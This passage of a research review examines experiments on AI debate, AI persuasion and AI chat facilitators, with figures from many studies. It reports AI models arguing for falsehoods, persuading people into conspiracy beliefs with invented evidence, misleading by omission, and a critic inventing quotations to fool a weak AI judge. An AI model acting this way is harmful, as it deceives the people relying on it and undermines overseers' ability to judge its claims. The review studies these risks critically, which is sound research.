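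In the consultancy sessions, the effect on judges depended on whether the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the single AI argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. A single AI that always argued for the truth would therefore have beaten debate by about 14 points. On these figures, a single adviser needs to be right about 70% of the time to match debate.

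Current models should meet that threshold on many factual questions. However, the calculation assumes that an honest mistake misleads people no more than an assigned falsehood does, and it may mislead them more. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were even less likely to notice a consultant's errors when its assigned answer was also the one the model would have chosen. The researchers suspect, but did not show, that this is because a model's own errors fall on harder questions. Those judges did somewhat worse with debate than with consultancy when the model's own answer was right, but much better when it was wrong.

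Debate therefore helps protect a forum when its AI is mistaken or the AI's operator has an agenda, but it makes people's judgments somewhat less accurate when the AI is reliable. The case for debate is strongest on questions where nobody can vouch for the AI in advance.

The judges' Brier scores were also better after debate than after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have given them a score of 0.25. They did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and much worse after consultancy (0.335). Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

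Nobody in the study read the AI's sources without also hearing the AI argue, so some of the gain from debate may come from the evidence people saw rather than from the debaters challenging each other.

### Judges who knew little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted by NeurIPS in 2026, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write debates on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. The study divided 507 participants among five conditions, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

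Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. These switches are better evidence for debate than the final scores, because the debate group started ten points lower and the nine-point gap at the end could easily be due to chance.

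Even so, 42% of the debate judges finished with the wrong answer. Among those who started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. That increase was large but not statistically significant in so small a group, and most of them still chose wrongly. The judges' overall accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that these judges had no verified quotations to settle a dispute.

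People's confidence after the debate was some guide to whether they were right. Across this group and the people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 74% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments. A moderator could use people's confidence to decide which questions need another look.

After the debate, another 89 people answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Someone who had read about the supersonic ban, for example, might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This comes close to testing whether people learned something they could use elsewhere. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 1.0).

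The paper nevertheless suggests that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for the question the AIs had debated. But the uncertainty about the difference between those two figures runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. With a sample of this size, the result is consistent with either a real transfer effect or none. Since the second question came straight after the debate, even a clear result would not have shown what people remember a week later.

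### Voting on a debate and talking it over

The highest human accuracy in the same study came from combining judges' answers. The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted by simple majority, although the members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards.

In a weighted vote, more confident members count for more. If two people choose one answer with confidences of 40 and 30, and a third chooses the other with a confidence of 90, the third person's answer wins by 90 to 70. Weighted votes were right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any human condition. But after the debate, weighted votes were right in only two more groups than a simple count (47 of 72, compared with 45), which is very little evidence that weighting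 is better.

Voting also makes the effect of the debate look larger. Individually, the same 216 people gained 13 points, while their groups gained 19. If three independent judges are each right 47% of the time, their majority is right about 46% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. The debate raised individual accuracy from below 50% to above it, so voting widened the difference. A forum can still use voting, because collecting private votes after a debate takes almost no effort.

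Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral human coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence meanwhile rose from 66 to 71. Everyone had already read the same arguments, so there were few new facts to bring out in discussion.

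The part of the study most like a forum with AI participants was a chat between one person and two AIs. After reading a debate, 105 people each joined a chat where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had already posted arguments for opposite answers. Each AI had an invented identity, and contributions were limited to 50 words over three turns. The human participants' accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the chat. None of these changes was significant. During the chat, nine people moved to the right answer and six moved away from it, while average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

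The researchers did not tell people whom they were talking to, so this result is not evidence about disclosed participants. The chat also resembled a second, shorter debate, in which the two AIs' effects cancelled out and neither AI added information that could not have appeared in the first. An AI in a forum might do more good if it had searched for new evidence, or more harm if it joined the majority. With 105 people, the experiment could also have missed a gain of several points.

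The same paper's worrying result about minorities who hold the right answer comes from all-AI panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, as in the panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time) than a wrong one (17.7%). Mixing different models again reversed the pattern. The outnumbered judges who were right had been slightly more confident than those who were wrong, so lower confidence does not explain why they gave way more often. After adjusting for confidence on both sides and for the number of tests, however, the imbalance among the copies could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

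Making the copies reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Much of that fall may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong. People did not have to agree, and they switched answers only 13 times during the group discussions, six times to the right answer and seven times away from it. There is no sign in those numbers that wrong answers spread, but a forum has little reason to demand unanimity when a private vote does at least as well.

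### What the debaters can see that the judge cannot

Debate seems to help most when it gives judges something they lack, which could be access to a hidden text, as in the story experiments, or an ability to spot errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the second possibility with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued alone for its own solution. This removed the forced lying that makes the usual form of consultancy easy for debate to outperform.

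The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting incorrect solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion instead of testing it. When one of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, had no critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with only 16% to 31% when it had one. Five pairings are too few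 to establish a rule, and people may not behave like small language models, but a forum should take seriously the possibility that a critic will encourage some readers to stop checking.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further exchanges changed almost no verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that the number of rounds made no significant difference. A forum AI could therefore post one specific objection and leave people to examine it, which would also keep the AIs from filling the thread.

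Very weak judges may be an exception. In their 2026 experiment on training with a critic, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge benefited more from an extra round of debate than the standard one, but it was also easier to fool. The critic began inventing quotations and accusing its opponent of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. The people who most need a debate to explain a subject may also be the least able to notice when a debater cheats, which is another reason to check quotations automatically.

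At the other extreme, a judge who already knows the answer has little to gain. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the debates on unfamiliar science without any planted belief, it went from 85% correct to 79%, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 started at about the same level and rose to 90%, so knowledge alone does not determine the outcome. Human judges who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than the others, which could also be chance. Debate may work best for people who can follow an argument but could not have produced it, though nobody has tested this directly by giving the same debates to people with different amounts of expertise.

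### How far a judge resembles a forum member

Every human judge in these experiments chose between two answers and could assume that one was right, so a judge who found a flaw in one side's case could safely pick the other. A forum member who finds a flaw in a proposal may only have learned that one of many proposals is bad. Fixed sides also force an AI to keep disputing a point it would otherwise concede. The critic in the work by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree, which seems a better model for a forum where the first answer is often correct.

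The arguments were also short. The debates on unfamiliar science ran to about 600 words at most, and those of Khan and colleagues to 900. Debates of that length leave little room for a long, tangled argument whose flaw nobody can find, so good results here don't show that people could handle one. A forum thread can run to many thousands of words, and its readers may join halfway through.

The judges were also unusually attentive. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their decisions best. The study of unfamiliar science recruited about 690 people and kept 507, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Judges in both studies were paid to read both sides. Forum readers can stop as soon as they find an argument they like, and many would fail the same checks.

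Finally, the judges were not part of a continuing community. They did not risk losing face in front of friends by changing their minds, or have to decide whether to trust an AI that had misled them a month earlier. Repeated contact could help if people learn which AI tends to be right. It could also lead members to leave the arguing to the AIs and put less effort into their own arguments. An eleven-minute experiment cannot distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months.

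## Experiments in which one AI argues with one person

In a debate, a second AI can answer the first one's false claims. Most experiments on AI persuasion have no second AI, so the person has to notice false claims alone. The best-known of these experiments had encouraging results, but their chatbots argued only against conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given their evidence and told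 to change their minds. A control group chatted with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, and both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Of those who discussed it, 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief was 12.3 points. Two months after the first experiment, the effect had not measurably shrunk. It would still have been about 12.7 points if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief.

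A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and their belief did not fall. That is a desirable result, but with so few people the data were consistent with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The model may also have had little evidence to use against theories that the historical record supported.

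In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether people lower their belief ratings just because an AI has made clear that the belief is disreputable, whatever its arguments. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with the same model, and some only read a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and by 9.3 points more than after the notice, so disapproval alone explains only a small part of the effect.

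Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect (49%) remained after a month. In the debunking group, average confidence had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen only to 70. But the control group's confidence had also drifted down, so some of the lasting fall would probably have happened anyway. The conversations did not change how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews, but among the 266 who had started out unfavourable, ratings rose by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat.

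### The same AI on the other side

A fair test must also have the AI argue for conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the AI's side, as in a consultancy. The paper is another version of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and some figures differ slightly between the two. Its three experiments involved 2,724 Americans, who each discussed a theory they had rated between 25 and 75 out of 100.

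In the first experiment, GPT-4o without safeguards changed belief about equally in both directions, raising it by 13.7 points when it argued for a claim and lowering it by 12.1 when it argued against. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air, and the participant finished at 99%. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9, depending on which side the AI argued.

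Participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking AI got lower ratings because it had to contradict people about theories they found partly credible. A forum that used members' ratings to choose between these two AIs would have wrongly kept the promoting one.

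The researchers also tested a correction. Everyone who had talked to the promoting AI read a notice that it might have misled them, then talked to another AI that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 14.6 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

The correction readily weakened the false beliefs, but it did not fully undo the effect of misleading people first. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12 or 13 points below where they started, roughly 6 to 10 points lower than those whom the AI had first misled and then corrected. The correction was also given under nearly ideal conditions. It came immediately, began by telling people that the earlier AI might have deceived them, and covered everything they had read. In a forum, someone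 who reads a misleading message may never see a reply posted days later.

### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which cut the effect of promotion to 4.8 points but left debunking at 11.2. According to an automated fact-checker, the average accuracy of the promoting AI's claims rose from 77 out of 100 in the second experiment to 90, close to the debunking AI's 91.

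Much of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it failed to make the case, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In many of them, the AI started out in favour of the theory but argued against it as it laid out the facts.

When the AI did argue for the theory, it must have raised belief by about 8 points, since the overall average was 4.8. The paper describes this as a 67% reduction from the second experiment. But 8 is about 67% of that experiment's 11.9, so the effect seems to have fallen by a third rather than by two-thirds. Among theories that the AI was willing to argue both for and against, debunking was 3.2 points stronger than promotion, half the difference in the headline figures.

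An AI can mislead without stating anything false, which psychologists call paltering. For example, it could truthfully report that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk but omit that recordings of the television broadcast survive. Of the conversations in which the AI promoted a belief, even the quarter with the most accurate claims raised that belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

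Instructing an AI to be accurate is easy and clearly worthwhile, but a moderator who checks its claims one at a time will miss deception by omission. Someone also has to ask what the AI left out. A debate opponent has a reason to do that, and so does any forum member who knows the missing fact.

### Questions with a known answer

Quiz questions allow a cleaner test than the conspiracy experiments, which measured belief in claims that were mostly, but not certainly, false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader tried to influence them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

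| Persuader | Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The gap between the columns could appear even if people couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Somebody who ignored the persuader and got 70% of the questions right would choose its answer 70% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The comparison with people who took the quiz alone is more informative. Claude made quiz takers more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Quiz takers also followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which did not happen with human persuaders.

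That decline may mean that people learn when to distrust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people do learn this, but only if somebody tells them the right answers. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", which was GPT-4.5. On the first four, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student, so it was right for about half of the students. In one experiment students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in another they did not.

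| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Followed it on the fifth, after seeing the correct answers | Followed it on the fifth, without seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who had not been shown the correct answers followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right every time. The same thing happened in a third experiment. Its last question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and on that question the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had not seen the correct answers, 38% gave up the right answer when the AI had a perfect record and 48% did when it had always been wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among students who had seen them, the figures were 67% and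 21%.

The conversations also worsened the students' calibration. In the first experiment, 51% of students answered the fifth question correctly before talking to the AI and 47% did afterwards. But their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a scale from a pure guess to certainty, or roughly from 60% sure to 88% sure. If every student had reported the average confidence, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.26 to about 0.42.

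Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when it argued for the truth rather than a falsehood with people who were 90% confident in their answer, but only about one point with people who were 50% confident. This was mainly because people who were confident in a right answer were harder to mislead, while those who were confident in a wrong answer remained fairly easy to correct. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not help people resist the AI's arguments.

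These students had no financial stake in their answers, and the researchers chose questions that people find hard, so the experiments may overstate how easily an AI could mislead a forum. But forum members seldom get a correct answer after each message, and most people consult an AI about things they are unsure of. A forum could supply some of the missing feedback by testing its AI on questions with known answers and posting the results beside the AI's name. Nobody in these experiments saw such a record, so its effect is unknown.

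### More facts, and more of them wrong

On the best available evidence, an AI persuades people most by giving them many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. The study covered 707 issues. They told some models to tell stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, and some to give facts and evidence. Facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

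Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions. The researchers randomised the instructions and the models but not the number of claims, so other features of fact-filled conversations may have contributed to the persuasion.

An automated check of 466,769 claims by the models rated 81% accurate, but the share tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came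 out more than two years later.

An AI can evidently be both persuasive and accurate, so a forum doesn't have to make its AI as unpersuasive as possible. The chatbots that debunked conspiracy theories also relied on facts, and theirs were nearly all true. The accuracy instruction in the 2026 experiments left debunking about as effective as before. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves found that one kind of training, in which open models imitated successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points without affecting persuasion.

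The false claims may not have helped the AI persuade people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An AI that tries to produce as many facts as possible may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

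The number of claims is also a problem. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A reader would see about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in one of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average one. Whether that reader is better informed depends on which claims they remember, and a survey of political opinions cannot measure that.

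In a forum, other members would have to check all 22 claims, which takes far longer than generating them. A limit of two or three sourced claims per message would probably make the AI somewhat less persuasive, but it would give people a realistic chance of finding the mistakes.

### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Most forum operators will not instruct their AI to persuade people, so it matters what a chatbot does without that instruction. In the comparison with deliberative polls, Hewitt and colleagues instructed their six models only to conceal the names of the model and its maker. Participants could open with a ready-made message asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner. Even so, 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views, and their answers moved by an average of about one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

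The average changes resembled those in the polls among people who had discussed the policy, but not in a control group that chatted about travel. This suggests that the resemblance came from what people discussed rather than from using a chatbot.

A chatbot can match the results of a deliberative poll without being right. Some of the proposals, such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, have no right answer because people disagree about fairness as well as the effects. Where facts do matter, a poll and a chatbot can match because they share a mistake. Suppose the briefing for a poll on new nuclear plants covered their low carbon emissions but left out construction delays, and a chatbot trained on similar documents did the same. Both would probably raise support. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who write the briefings cannot choose their contents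 from a neutral standpoint. A chatbot might also have good reason to move people in the opposite direction from a 2021 poll if it has newer information.

Averages can also match when individual opinions change in different ways. The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the chats, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this. If they are right, a private chatbot is a poor substitute for the part of a deliberative poll in which people have to listen to each other.

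The models had similar effects on participants' opinions, even though participants liked some better than others. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most questions about the conversation, but its effect on their views was not significantly different. As with the conspiracy chatbots, people's ratings of an AI were a poor indicator of how it had affected their beliefs.

### What changes when other people can reply

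These experiments assign people to conversations at random, so they can establish that a conversation caused a change in belief. Each conversation is private, involves one person, and usually covers a single topic. An AI that posts in a forum, however, sends the same message to many people, who can reply to it.

Other participants' replies could make a forum much safer than a private chat. If an AI makes a false claim to ten people separately and only one knows it is false, the other nine may believe it. In a thread, that person can explain the mistake to the rest. The students who were confidently right in the quiz experiments were the hardest to mislead, so they are the most likely to correct the AI. But they would have to be willing to contradict a fluent AI in public, and the others would have to read the reply. The correction in the conspiracy experiments was another private chat that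 participants had to sit through, so its success is weak evidence that a reply they could scroll past would also work.

An AI's mistake could also do more damage in a forum than in a private chat, because it can push many people the same way instead of affecting only one. Their errors then no longer cancel out when they vote. People persuaded early may repeat the claim in their own words, and later readers could mistake this for independent support.

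A rival AI could post the fact that the first one left out, as in the debate experiments, but two AIs would give people twice as much to read. Attention is already a problem with one AI. The British participants were paid to take part and talked to the AI for about nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey. Forum members who skim may be harder for an AI to persuade, but they are also less likely to reach a message correcting the AI.

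## Experiments with AI facilitators in small group chats

An AI facilitator that offers no answer should be less risky than a chatbot that argues for one, because it gives people no conclusion to adopt. It still influences what a group talks about by repeating some remarks and not others, prompting quiet members, or objecting to a choice the group is about to make. Researchers have tested such facilitators on small groups of strangers in text chats. The strongest evidence that these facilitators help comes from a task with a right answer.

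### Choosing the best candidate

In the 2026 hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three chose a professor from three candidates, each rated on ten attributes such as teaching and funding. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which was A with four, while B and C had three each. All members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The researchers divided the ratings so that one member's information favoured A, another's B and the third's C.

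The member who favoured B had the most to learn, because their sheet showed three exceptional ratings for B and only one for A. They could be sure A was better only after hearing about A's mentorship, teaching and collaborations, which the other two members knew about.

Forty-six groups talked without an AI. In another 46, GPT-5 posted messages that the whole group could see, and in the last 46, each member had a private GPT-5 facilitator. Both versions sent a summary, a nudge or an objection only if it scored above 70 out of 100. Summaries scored higher when people repeated themselves or discussed several things at once. Nudges scored higher when someone had been silent for eight to ten messages, and objections scored higher when everyone agreed without considering alternatives. If anyone posted while the AI was preparing its message, the system discarded the draft and started again so that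 the AI did not reply to an outdated version of the conversation.

The AI did not know the ratings, but the instructions for the shared version listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could ask the right person about funding, for example. A facilitator in an ordinary forum rarely knows who has the missing facts.

With either version of the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose A, compared with 32.6% without one. Groups with the shared AI also revealed more of the six private facts about A, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7 without an AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without an AI could easily be due to chance. But for the same amount of discussion, they repeated commonly known facts only about half as often.

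*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger experiment with less encouraging results. In it, 1,475 people in groups of five worked on a hidden-profile task, and some groups had a human or AI facilitator. According to Córdova and colleagues, the AI led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions, and it performed about as well as participants assigned to facilitate.

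Córdova and colleagues think their AI did better because each kind of message addressed a known cause of failure. Their task may also have been easier than most. In many hidden profiles, as in the choice between clinic sites, everyone starts out favouring the same wrong option. In their task, one person in three started out favouring the right option, and this disagreement gave the group an immediate reason to compare what its members knew.

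### Separating accuracy from agreement

Because only unanimous groups counted as successes, some of the improvement could come from doubters giving in to two members who were already right. The payment rules encouraged this, since members earned a bonus of $1.50 each only if all three chose the best candidate. Once two had settled on A, a member who voted for B was certain to lose the bonus, while one who went along might earn it. The votes therefore reflect what people were willing to accept as well as what they believed. Every group had the same bonus, so the bonus alone cannot explain the AI's effect. But an AI that keeps summarising the discussion may make it clearer which way the group is leaning, which would make it easier to go along.

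The paper reports how much the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, but not individual votes. These odds ratios and the number of correct groups imply the following counts.

| Outcome | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| The vote was split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

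The AI mainly turned split groups into unanimous ones. When groups agreed, they were right about as often with the AI as without it. Compared with the groups that had no AI, 14 or 15 more groups reached agreement, and in each case 11 more agreed on A, the correct candidate. If the AI had merely pushed people to agree on any of the three candidates, only about five of those extra groups would have chosen A.

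It is unclear how many individuals the AI helped. Without it, the unanimous groups contributed 45 correct votes and the 23 split groups contributed between 0 and 46, so between 33% and 66% of individuals chose A. The range is 57% to 70% with the private AI and 57% to 68% with the shared AI. Because these ranges overlap, the gain in individual accuracy could be large or zero. If every split group had exactly one correct vote, individual accuracy would have risen from 49% to about 63%, a smaller gain than the headline 24 points.

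Córdova and colleagues also used the transcripts to work out which members had enough information, from their own sheet and the facts others had posted, to tell that A was best. Of the 11 additional successes with the private AI, nine came from groups in which at most one member did. At least two people in each of those groups therefore voted for A without enough evidence to know it was best. They may have sensibly trusted the third member, or learned something from vague messages such as "A has the most exceptionals", which the researchers didn't count because they name no attribute.

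The shared AI did better on this check. Seven of its 11 additional successes came from groups in which two or three members had enough evidence to identify A. This suggests that the shared AI helped people reason from the facts, while the private one mainly helped them agree. The two facilitators may therefore have had quite different effects on what people understood, despite their identical success rates. But the analysis was exploratory and the numbers are small, so this is only a possibility.

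### What the objections contributed

The hiring experiment doesn't show whether the devil's advocate messages helped. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while 56% of people with the private AI and 76% of those with the shared AI saw an objection. Comparing groups that received objections with groups that didn't would be misleading, because the AI objected when people agreed quickly. Those groups might have been careless or might have found the answer early.

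The AI's objections could also have steered groups away from a correct choice. Its instructions were to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival. If the group had correctly settled on A, the AI would argue for B or C. Such objections are useful only if groups with good reasons tend to keep their choice and groups with bad reasons tend to change theirs. To test this, researchers would need to give objections to a random selection of groups, and then count how many groups with and without objections moved towards the correct choice and how many moved away from it.

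In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues described an AI devil's advocate for groups that make decisions with an AI's advice. Two of them later worked on the hiring experiment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Amplifying Minority Voices* when they warn that groups can rely too heavily on AI input. They also point out that a person who plays devil's advocate may lose standing in the group. An AI has no standing to lose, which makes it a natural candidate for the role, but a group may find it easy to ignore for the same reason.

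### Dividing money between charities

Many group decisions have no right answer, so researchers look at how the AI changes agreement, choices and participation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three were asked how to divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, every person divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split with their group for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

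In the larger of their two experiments, 675 participants were split into groups, and every group tried each of three conditions once. In one, people talked without an AI. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the discussion. In the third, the same model looked for common problems, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions to address them. Participants knew when an AI was present.

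Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit, though, because people agreed so much anyway. Half the groups scored at least 91 out of 100 for agreement after their first discussion. Everyone also had the same information about the charities, so there were no private facts for an AI to draw out. The result is weak evidence about whether a facilitator could help people who disagree.

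The AI did change where some of the money went. The share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than without an AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. An even three-way split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger change is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Their test may also overstate the certainty of the result if they treated group members as independent, since everyone in a group had read the same chat. But the difference (p < 0.001) is unlikely to have arisen by chance, even after checking nine charities and two facilitators.

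Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI changed the allocations by repeating numbers. For example, if one person suggested giving a charity nothing and the AI restated this as a proposal for the group to consider, the suggestion would look more official and people would start negotiating from zero. This could happen even if the model had no view about women's charities and nobody had told it to favour an option.

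Nobody can say that the new allocation was worse, and people in a group without an AI also influence each other by naming numbers first. But many groups may use the same AI, so its influence on a charity's share would not cancel out across groups as the influence of different members tends to. A forum might reduce the problem by having its AI summarise people's reasons without their numbers, or list every proposal together, but no experiment like this has included either remedy.

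Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it had included everyone. In their written explanations, 90 of those who liked the summarising version best and 106 of those who liked the questioning version best mentioned inclusion. Yet the AI did not make participation more equal. The number of messages each member sent varied about as much with either version as without an AI, and groups averaged 14 messages with an AI and 15 without one.

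Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be too strong. In ratings given right after each discussion, people felt no more heard with an AI present (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5). The sense of inclusion appeared only when people explained their preferences at the end. Message counts also don't fully measure inclusion, because someone who speaks only once may reasonably feel included if others take the point seriously.

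The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared three models that had the same simple instructions. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 539 words and Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226. Participants preferred the two wordier models, so a forum that chose its facilitator by popularity would have picked one that wrote about five times as much as the participants combined.

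### Posting arguments that nobody has raised

ArgumentBot has a narrower job, which is to compare a chat with a list of expert arguments and post ones the group has missed. Vuk and colleagues tested it in 2024 on groups of four or five British adults, who spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. The bot posted a missing argument after two, five and eight minutes. In the first experiment, which had 1,786 participants, the bot was called either "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". Both versions increased the number of different arguments people used.

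The second experiment, with 2,611 participants, added versions labelled as AI. The table gives the effects on individuals, in standard deviations, compared with groups that had no bot.

| Name shown | Different arguments each person used | Feeling that the discussion was representative | Different arguments per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | – | – | 15.4 |
| Alex | −0.01 | −0.07 | 16.2 |
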